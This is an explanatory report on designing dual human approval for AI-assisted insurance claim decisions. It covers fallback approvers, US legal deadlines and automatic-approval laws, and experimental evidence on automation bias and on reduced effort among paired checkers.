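A fallback approver must have the same qualifications as the person they replace. In the earlier example with distinct roles, an adjuster and a medical reviewer missed 9 of 50 errors, while two adjusters missed about 17. If a claims manager stands in for an absent medical reviewer, the insurer loses the benefit of the medical reviewer's different expertise, but the file still shows two approvals. The fallback must also be legally allowed to make the decision. Minnesota, for example, requires a physician in the same or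 a similar specialty to decide on clinical denials, so a nurse could not stand in for that physician.

The other approver can't be the fallback, even if that person holds both qualifications. A physician who also works as an adjuster might be able to answer both sets of questions, but would probably repeat any misreading in both. Ideally, the fallback also shouldn't report to the other approver. eCFR's *Claims procedure*, the online text of the federal regulation on employer benefit plans, applies the same principle to appeals.

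The fallback approver also needs a form with the decision left blank. If the software fills in its own recommendation and the approver has to object to change it, the AI's answer stands whenever the approver is too busy to respond. With a short timer as well, the second approval becomes a formality.

An insurer could also misuse timeouts to replace reviewers it finds inconvenient. For example, a manager could give a medical reviewer who often supports claimants two hours to read 900 pages before the case moves to someone stricter. One protection is to count late objections. If the original reviewer rejects a denial after the fallback approver has approved it but before the insurer has acted on it, the case should go to state 5 as a disagreement.

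When a plan denies a claim for disability benefits, the federal regulation requires it to explain in the denial letter why it disagreed with any medical or vocational expert it consulted, whether or not it relied on that expert's advice. So if a plan rejects one reviewer's opinion and asks another reviewer, it must still explain why it disagreed with the first. The regulation also bars plans from basing pay or promotion on how likely someone is to support denials.

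### Legal limits on decision time

The law sets deadlines for the insurer's whole decision, and both approvers have to fit within them. The main limits in three areas of US insurance are:

| Decision | Urgent requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid | 72 hours | 7 calendar days |
| Prior authorization in plans sold on HealthCare.gov | 72 hours | 15 days |
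| Employer health plan, before treatment | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Employer health plan, after treatment | No separate limit | 30 days |
| Employer disability plan | No separate limit | 45 days |
| Florida residential property claim | No separate limit | 60 days |

The seven-day limit for prior authorization took effect in January 2026, replacing a 14-day limit for insurers in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care. CMS (2024) says it also covers the Children's Health Insurance Program but doesn't apply to drugs. In April 2026, the agency proposed a seven-day limit for HealthCare.gov plans, starting in October 2027. Those plans would also have 72 hours to decide on drugs, or 24 in urgent cases, according to CMS (2026). In late September, the agency still described this as a proposal.

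These deadlines include weekends. In the 2024 rule, CMS gives the example of an urgent request that arrives at 1 a.m. on a Sunday, which the insurer must answer by 1 a.m. on Wednesday. One commenter asked the agency to count business days for ordinary requests, because reviewers work on those days, but the agency kept calendar days. Employer plans also count weekends and holidays, according to the Labor Department's guide *Filing a Claim for Your Health Benefits*.

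Employer plans can extend some of these limits. A health plan can extend the deadline for a non-urgent claim once, by up to 15 days, and a disability plan can extend its deadline up to twice, by 30 days each time. The reason for the extension must be beyond the plan's control, so a reviewer's holiday would probably not qualify. The plan must also notify the claimant before the current period ends. The period starts when the claimant files, even if documents are missing, but it pauses if the plan extends it to wait for them.

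In Florida, an insurer must pay or deny all or part of a property claim within 60 days of receiving notice. Florida Statutes' *Insurer's duty to acknowledge communications regarding claims; investigation* (2025) lets the state regulator add up to 30 days after a declared emergency, a data breach or a computer problem. An insurer whose claims software fails can't extend the deadline on its own.

A Florida insurer that pays late owes interest from the day it received notice of the claim. On a $300,000 claim at an assumed 8% a year, paying on day 61, one day late, costs about $4,000 in interest, and each further day costs about $66. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to meet the deadline but little financial reason to hurry after missing it. Missing the deadline also breaks the state's insurance law, but customers can't sue for that alone.

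### When silence counts as approval

Some states treat an unanswered prior authorization request as approved. Indiana Code's *Automatic authorization for failure to comply with deadlines or requirements* (2026), added in 2025, applies this rule whenever the reviewing organization misses a deadline or breaks any other requirement of the same chapter. North Dakota Century Code's *Failure to comply* (2026) is almost identical. Tennessee treats a request as approved after 72 hours, plus one business day in some cases, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

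New Jersey's rule is narrower. If the insurer doesn't respond in time, it can't later refuse to pay on the ground that the hospital or doctor lacked authorization, according to the Counsel Stack copy of the law on the same site. The insurer could presumably still refuse on other grounds, such as an exclusion in the plan. If the hospital or doctor doesn't answer a request for necessary information within 72 hours, the law treats the authorization request as withdrawn.

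Many other states have only set deadlines. *Prior Authorization Reform Heats Up*, from Georgetown's health insurance research center, CHIR, describes new limits in eight states, ranging from 24 to 72 hours for urgent requests and from 2 to 15 days for others. Nebraska will cut its limit for urgent requests to 48 hours in 2028, according to Becker's *State laws now in effect push insurers for quicker prior authorization responses*.

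CMS declined to make approval automatic when an insurer in the federal programs misses a deadline. It advises doctors to contact the insurer and ask why. In Medicare Advantage, a missed deadline counts as a denial that the patient can appeal, under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. If the insurer then misses the deadline for a standard appeal, the denial counts as upheld, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and upheld denials go to an independent reviewer. A case could reach that reviewer without the insurer ever deciding it, but few would, because patients rarely appeal.

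If an employer plan misses a deadline, the claimant can sue without finishing the plan's appeals, though a lawsuit is little help to someone who needs an operation next week. Disability claims have an exception for violations that are trivial, harmless and have a good reason behind them.

These laws change the effect of requiring two approvals. In the earlier example, a rule that both approvers must agree to approve or deny a claim left 180 of 1,000 claims open, which has the same effect as a denial while they remain open. In Indiana, a prior authorization request still open at the deadline becomes an approval. If the insurer sends its answer late, the patient gets the treatment even if both approvers rejected the request.

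Automatic approval gives insurers a strong reason to answer on time but not necessarily to answer well, because an insurer that is running late can deny the request in the last hour. If the denial needs a clinician's signature, the clinician then has very little time to read the file. The insurer may also be able to gain time by asking for more documents. Under North Dakota Century Code's *Prior authorization* (2026), the 72 hours for an urgent request start only when the insurer has all the information it needs. Tennessee limits this by requiring insurers to ask for everything they need within the original time limit. Insurers don't have to report how many deadlines they miss, so it is hard to know how often requests are approved automatically or how many denials arrive just before the deadline.

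### Setting the timers

It is safest to start from the legal limit and count back. The insurer needs time to write and send the decision, and before that, time for a manager to settle a disagreement or find another approver. The fallback's turn comes before that, and the original approvers get what remains. An invented timetable, counted from when the insurer receives the request or claim, might look like this:

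| Step | 72-hour request | 7-day request | 60-day Florida claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both requests go out | Hour 4 | Day 1 | Day 30 |
| Unanswered requests go to fallbacks | Hour 24 | Day 3 | Day 37 |
| Unresolved cases go to a manager | Hour 48 | Day 5 | Day 44 |
| The insurer sends its decision | Hour 66 | Day 6 | Day 55 |
| Legal limit | Hour 72 | Day 7 | Day 60 |

Florida pauses the clock if a policyholder takes more than 10 days to supply important information, but only if the insurer asked for it at least 15 days before the deadline. If an engineer first opens the file on day 50 and finds a document missing, it is too late for a request to pause the clock. In the timetable, the review periods for both the engineer and any fallback approver end by day 44, just before that cutoff.

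For urgent requests, weekends are the main problem. If a request arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the legal deadline is 5 p.m. on Monday. Approvers who work from nine to five on weekdays would first see it with eight hours left, long after it was due to go to the fallbacks and then to a manager. If Monday is a public holiday, the deadline passes before they return. An insurer that requires two approvals for these cases needs people in both roles at weekends. New Jersey's law requires insurers and hospitals to have staff available to respond from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. every day of the week.

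The timetable should also allow time to read the file. A fallback approver who starts on a 900-page file late on the last day can either miss the deadline or sign without reading it all. To prevent this, the insurer could alert the fallback as soon as the original request goes out, or shorten the first approver's turn for long files. Either change would waste some reviewer time when the first approver was about to answer anyway.

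## Experiments on one person checking an AI recommendation

Deadlines and fallback approvers ensure that somebody answers a request, but that person may have barely looked at the file. The calculations so far mostly assumed that an approver catches 60% of wrong recommendations. Researchers have tested how well people catch such errors, often by planting them in AI advice and counting how many they miss. In the experiments below, each participant decided alone, and none of the tasks involved an insurance claim.

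A reviewer makes what psychologists call an error of commission when she accepts a wrong recommendation, for example by approving $90,000 for a second operation that the van claimant's records don't support. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem that the AI never raised, such as the scan missing from its summary. She has to doubt the AI's recommendation to avoid an error of commission, but to avoid an error of omission she has to search the file without knowing whether there is anything to find.

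The software's settings affect which failure is more likely. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), a study of video labelling, distinguishes a "restrained" AI, which tries to avoid false alarms, from a "zealous" one, which tries to miss nothing. A restrained fraud detector leaves more fraud for the adjuster to find, while a zealous one gives her more false alarms to dismiss. The experiments below mainly measure whether people accept bad advice, so they provide much less evidence about problems the AI never flagged.

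### 2,784 people checking figures

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept or reject each figure. The researchers had actually chosen the figures. They scored participants' responses to the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

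Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the table but broke a rule about which emissions count. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge.

The average catch rate across the four errors was about 67%, close to the 60% assumed earlier. But the rate differed widely between errors, and that difference would matter in claims too. For example, anyone who compares two numbers can spot a mistyped hospital bill, but only someone who knows the policy's exclusions will object to an accurate bill for an excluded treatment.

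Half of the participants had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was about the same. An insurer creates the same incentive to agree with the software if it requires a written explanation only for overriding it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75.

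People's attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and the more skeptical ones caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so making an enthusiastic adjuster more skeptical might not make her better at checking.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many errors people missed because of the AI and how many they missed because the tables were hard. Someone looking up the figure without AI might have broken the same rule.

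### Physicians given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

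Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when some of the advice was wrong, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians gave the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the bad advice affected only the three cases that contained it, it lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points on average.

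Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

The training did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias. Other measures may help more. Cues about the AI's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points in a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

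### How accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls

Suppose a medical reviewer decides 100 cases without AI and gets 70 right, while software gets 90 of the same cases right. Without AI, she gets 63 of those 90 right, and 7 of the 10 that the software gets wrong. After seeing the software's recommendations, she gets 83 of the 90 right and 3 of the 10. Her total rises from 70 to 86, but her catch rate, the share of the software's wrong cases that she gets right, falls from 70% to 30%. The total rises because the software is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so she gains more correct decisions by following it than she loses.

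*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. They answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI than without it.

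The paper's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. Separating those cases gives:

| Correct answers | When the AI was right (644) | When the AI was wrong (92) | All decisions (736) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
| Physicians after seeing the AI's answer | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |
| AI alone | 644 (100%) | 0 | 644 (88%) |

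When the AI was wrong, the physicians' share of correct answers fell from 52% to 34%. The 34% may understate how often physicians rejected the AI's wrong answer, because a physician could reject it and still choose another wrong one. But in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people check an AI's recommendations. If the physicians reacted to right and wrong answers at the same rates, even an AI that was wrong 45% of the time would slightly raise their overall accuracy.

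The physicians with AI help were also less accurate than the AI alone. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors but answered wrongly in 67 cases where the AI was right. If the AI's answer were a recommendation on a claim, those 67 would be false stops. Review would then be worthwhile only if a missed error cost at least 2.2 times as much as a false stop, before counting the physicians' pay. That is plausible for a large settlement, but the case for a human reviewer would then depend on the relative cost of the two mistakes rather than on people being more accurate than the software.

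When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought that none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the most believable wrong answers may have come with the most believable sources. Still, the result suggests a risk in claims software that cites the medical file. A reviewer may find a recommendation more convincing because it cites page 412, even if she misreads that page.

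These physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. Most claims software shows its recommendation first, so a medical reviewer might do worse than the physicians who answered first.

### Lenders and hiring staff

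Lending is closer to insurance than dermatology is, because the reviewer decides about money on an employer's behalf. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications. They varied how much the evaluators knew about the applicant and whether the evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. Unlike the dermatology physicians and their AI, the evaluators and algorithm together outperformed either one alone.

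In an interview in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the three researchers, said the algorithm was already highly accurate. The gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to disagree, although they didn't disagree much more often. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

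The most useful signal was a mismatch between the algorithm's recommendation and the reasons given for it. The van claim may contain an example. The software flags one clinic's billing as unusual, but its proposed settlement includes $120,000 for medical bills so far. An adjuster who sees both can ask whether the clinic's bills are in that total. The missing scan gives no such signal. A summary can be consistent without it, so evidence that people catch contradictions doesn't show that they catch omissions.

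*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third had no AI, a third had a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality, and a third had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The models were right 85% to 92% of the time in the researchers' own tests, but these figures may be too high because the researchers didn't use a separate test set.

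Participants largely ignored the AI. Even when it rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and on average they earned no more with the AI than without it. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

Yet the generic AI changed their choices. Participants without AI somewhat favored women, while those with the generic AI favored men, as the AI did. They knew it used gender, and they were no less likely to follow it than the fair AI.

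Reviewers who reject a lot of advice are not necessarily rejecting the bad advice, so insurers and regulators should be careful when interpreting the override rate. A rate near zero suggests that nobody is checking, but a high rate could come from reviewers who reject good recommendations and accept biased ones.

### Whether experts do better on familiar work

Many experiments on automation bias use volunteers or artificial tasks, and professionals may be harder to mislead in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data or make decisions. Most of the tools were explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output. Among studies of experts doing realistic tasks, three found weaker automation bias and four found none.

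The seven studies used different tasks and tools. The review sorts studies into categories and does not estimate an overall effect size. It describes the research as full of contradictions, including over whether experts show automation bias at all. But it offers a plausible reason why experts might differ from non-experts: they can often decide from the raw data, so they depend less on the AI's explanation.

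An experiment on real decisions also suggests that experts can resist AI. Two equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, so which prediction a decision-maker sees is partly arbitrary. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a randomized field experiment in college admissions and found that these differences hardly affected the experts' decisions. This is good evidence against blind deference in that setting. It would be less reassuring if the experts were ignoring the algorithm altogether, since they would then gain nothing when it was right.

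Other studies show experts deferring to AI in their own work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

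Clinicians also missed errors by older medical software, despite the consequences for patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. They still did much better than the radiologists.

Expertise probably helps most when the reviewer can easily reach her own answer from the original evidence. A heart tracing is short, and a cardiologist can read it without the computer. A medical reviewer may be able to judge a spinal scan in the same way, but she has no comparable way to check whether the van's policy was in force. On that question, she is more like Beck and colleagues' online participants than like the radiologists. This difference is another reason to give the two approvers separate questions.

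### Years of the same work

Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, and the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for their cases. An approver might use the same software for years, and could come to trust it too much, get tired of its warnings, or learn when it tends to be wrong.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist human decisions. Only 51 of them dealt with changes in people's behavior over repeated use. They propose measuring four effects:

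- The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when a person gets AI help for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the further change if she has had that help on every earlier decision.
- The global effect is the sum of those two, and compares constant AI help with none at all.
- The skilling effect is the difference that remains when someone used to the AI has to work without it, compared with someone who never had it.

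Suppose AI help raises the share of correct decisions by 8 percentage points on first use, and habituation then lowers it by 10, for an overall loss of 2 points. A one-hour trial would measure roughly the 8-point gain, and an insurer that relied on it would buy a tool that eventually made its decisions worse. A short trial could also make a tool look worse than it would turn out to be, if reviewers start out distrustful and learn which recommendations to accept.

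The paper provides definitions, a trial design and simulations, but no new measurements of people at work, so it doesn't settle which of these is more common. The few direct tests reported there and elsewhere have found little effect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants' later answers were no different whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. That experiment lasted nine minutes, which is far too short to observe habits forming. Wang and Baiocchi also cite a field experiment with a judge deciding whom to release before trial. It found no evidence that seeing the algorithm in earlier cases affected later decisions, but it may have been too weak to detect an effect.

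Insurance approvers may have more opportunity to become complacent about an AI than to learn when to trust it. People learn this by finding out when the AI was wrong, which approvers often can't do. If the van claimant signs a release and her nerve damage appears a year later, the medical reviewer may never hear about it. The adjuster normally won't be told that a settlement was $90,000 too high. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews complained about the same lack of feedback on their own performance and the AI's.

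Reviewers who rely on AI may also lose skill. A medical reviewer who has spent five years reading AI summaries may be slower or less thorough when the software fails and she has to read 900 pages herself. These experiments don't show how large that loss would be, but an insurer could measure it by having reviewers decide some cases without AI each month.

### From experiments to large claims

A wrong AI recommendation can make a competent person's decision worse. This has happened with experienced physicians and with physicians trained in AI, so it probably applies to senior adjusters and medical reviewers too. The exact rates at which people caught wrong recommendations are much less likely to apply.

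A $400,000 claim has higher stakes than an online task, and the approver's name is on the decision, which should encourage care. The heart-tracing study suggests that high stakes and accountability don't eliminate errors, though they may be why clinicians rejected most of the wrong diagnoses. Accountability can also discourage people from overruling the software, because an adjuster who does so and turns out to be wrong may have more to explain than one who followed it. In Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A medical reviewer whose employer wants fewer second operations might therefore object more readily to a wrong approval than to a wrong denial.

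The experiments also used much shorter cases than a claims approver may face. Each of Beck and colleagues' tables fit on a screen and took about a minute. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A claims approver may have several days, but checking one sentence of an AI summary could mean searching hundreds of pages. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people objected less when they had to type one number to object. If so little effort discourages objections, approvers may check even less of a 900-page file, and experiments with short cases would then overestimate the share of errors they catch.

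The AI in these experiments also made errors unrealistically often. It was wrong in 57% of the scored tables, 50% of the cases with faulty advice in Pakistan, 30% of the later mammograms and 12.5% of the dermatology decisions. Good claims software might be wrong 5% of the time or less. At 5%, a medical reviewer who reads five files a week would see about 13 wrong recommendations a year. If she caught 34% of them, or about four, she might reasonably conclude that the software hardly ever makes mistakes.

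Better models make this problem harder, because their remaining errors will be rarer and probably harder to spot. The dermatology physicians saw answers generated with Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. With GPT-5, the same system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, and newer models are stronger.

Suppose reviewers checked 1,000 claim recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and responded to them as the dermatology physicians did to the AI's answers. They would catch about 17 errors, compared with 30 in the earlier example, and make about 99 false stops instead of 48. Only about one in seven of their objections would be right. A second approver would have about 33 errors left to find, instead of 20, and so could add more, provided that the same recommendation didn't mislead both approvers.

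## Experiments and trials with two checkers

Hospitals, airlines and factories have long used a second person to catch errors the first misses, and researchers have compared pairs with single checkers in several such settings. The second person adds anywhere from almost nothing to slightly more than the formula for independent reviewers predicts. The benefit depends largely on whether the two work at the same time, whether one sees the other's answer, and whether anyone will look at their individual results.

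### Two people watching the same automation

*Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, describes an experiment in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to a gauge or to a point on the map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by looking at the screen.

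On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If each member of a pair had missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, the pair would have missed about 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a gain that large.

The co-pilot in these pairs had less power than a second approver. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a wrong instruction went ahead unless the co-pilot noticed it and spoke up in time. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Under dual sign-off, the insurer can't act until the second person answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about having a colleague present than about needing that colleague's approval.

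Skitka also varied the training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose trainers had explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

A parallel study at NASA found that two-person crews of professional pilots make these errors too, but it didn't test pilots alone, so it couldn't show whether they would make more. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) also found no obvious benefit from working in a crew.

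Cymek and colleagues tested whether people in pairs put in less effort, which the aviation experiments had not measured. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Each participant ordered chemicals and changed coolant alone, and also monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. Half of them believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the system too. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings, as a medical reviewer might open the scan and the surgeon's note behind one sentence of an AI summary.

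People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses. People with a partner fully checked 85, a quarter fewer. In each pair, at least one partner checked an average of 125 diagnoses. This was 13 more than a single person checked, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the second person had not made the system more reliable. With so few participants, though, the data can't rule out a modest gain. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would together have covered about 137, so social loafing seems to have removed about half of what a second person could have added.

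The loss also grew during the session. People working alone checked slightly more over time, while people in pairs checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' lead disappeared after the first eight minutes. The automation never failed, so the partners had no reason to become more careful.

Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people check less when they have a partner. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same with 46 participants, and also found that people who shared the task were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. According to Cymek and colleagues, neither experiment could show whether pairs did better overall, because people working alone were already checking nearly everything.

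*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

A 25% loss would usually still leave some benefit from adding a second approver. If it cut each claims approver's catch rate from 60% to 45%, a pair would stop about 35 of 50 errors. With full effort, one approver would stop 30 and a pair would stop 42. The loss would cancel the whole benefit only if people working alone caught about 89% of errors, or if partners tended to miss the same ones.

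Some pairs in the 2018 experiments expected feedback on their individual performance. Each member checked about as much as a person working alone and found about as many failures, so together they found more than one person did. Manzey and colleagues had also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing. An insurer's records identify who signed each approval, but that is not the same as telling approvers how many errors each of them missed. An adjuster who knows that nobody will count the errors they miss is closer to the participants who loafed.

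More approvers might make loafing worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) that assumes each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, a crew of two or three still does better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The calculation is a reason for caution about adding a medical reviewer to a claim that an adjuster, a supervisor and a claims manager already have to sign.

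### One checker after another

Many checks happen in sequence. For example, a second nurse recalculates a dose, or a claims manager reads a file after the adjuster has finished with it. The second person may or may not see what the first decided.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested both arrangements on a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred, grainy images for the letter E, which stood for a tumor, while ignoring the letter F, which stood for harmless tissue. They used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. An E appeared in 10% of the images, with 36 Es in total. A colored frame warned participants who spent more than about nine seconds on an image, but they could continue.

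In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but their computers were not connected. Cymek later combined the first and second inspectors' data into pairs and counted an E as found if either person had marked it. A dual sign-off rule works the same way if an E stands for a wrong recommendation, because either approver's objection is enough to stop it.

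In one experiment, second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks. In the other, they saw marks that they believed were their partner's but that Cymek had placed. These marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the session, and there were none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had stopped paying attention.

| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
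|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: letters found, out of 9 per quarter | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks visible: letters found, out of 9 in the last quarter | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When the marks were hidden, both inspectors searched for about as long as people working alone and examined about as much of each image. Together they found 71% of the letters. One person working alone found 40%, and two people working independently at that rate would find 65%.

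When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap seemed to arise because first inspectors, who knew a colleague would see their work, tried harder than usual. In the last quarter, with no marks to guide them, second inspectors found about as many letters as people working alone. Pairs found 67% of the letters, nearly the same as with hidden marks.

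These results are encouraging for dual sign-off, but the experiments were small. Cymek chose the number of participants to detect large differences between groups, so moderate loafing could have gone unnoticed. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second inspectors also rated their effort somewhat lower than first inspectors did, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

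The letter task also made false alarms unusually rare, because an E is hard to mistake once uncovered. With hidden marks, adding a second inspector produced about 11 more finds over the whole session and only 1.4 more false alarms. Claims are harder to judge, since two competent physicians can disagree about whether a crash damaged a disc. In the earlier calculation for claims, the second reviewer added 12 catches and 45 false stops.

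Other experiments found a larger effect from seeing a colleague's work. According to Cymek, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people look for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. People spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) found something similar when participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less and found fewer defects than people working alone. Those who couldn't see the ratings didn't loaf. Together, pairs still found more defects than single people, whether or not the ratings were visible. Cymek suggests that loafing was worse than in the letter search because of the other tasks. If so, a medical reviewer with a long queue of files would be more tempted to rely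 on the adjuster than a reviewer with time to spare.

A colleague's performance may matter more than their reputation. In another study that Cymek reviews, participants searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and other flaws. Some second inspectors had heard that their partner was highly experienced but could see that this partner had found only 66% of the flaws. They found as many of the remaining flaws as second inspectors who had heard nothing about their partner's experience.

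That is awkward for insurers, because a good adjuster working with good software looks like the reliable colleague in these experiments. If 95% of the software's recommendations are right and the adjuster stops more than half of the wrong ones, about 98% of the approved cases that reach the medical reviewer will be sound. After a few months, she has good reason to trust the adjuster's approvals and to read new cases less closely.

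### Whether hiding the answer is enough

The workflow described earlier sends both requests at once and hides each approver's answer from the other. The letter search and the 2022 experiments support hiding the answers. But partners in the simulated chemical plant couldn't see each other's checks either, and they still put in less effort because they knew someone else was responsible for the same task.

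One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the chemical plant task didn't have to respond. If they ignored a diagnosis, it disappeared after five seconds and the automation carried on. In the letter search, each inspector had to work through every folder of images before passing it on. Dual sign-off is more like the letter search, since every approver has to answer every request. But an approver can still click "approve" without opening the file, much as the chemical plant operators let a diagnosis pass.

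None of these experiments compared simultaneous and sequential review on the same task, so they can't show which is better. The individual feedback that restored effort in the 2018 experiments would be useful with either arrangement.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, the closest everyday equivalent to dual sign-off. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, only three of them randomized. It found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks.

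*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically, since it takes about 1,160 double-checks to prevent one error.

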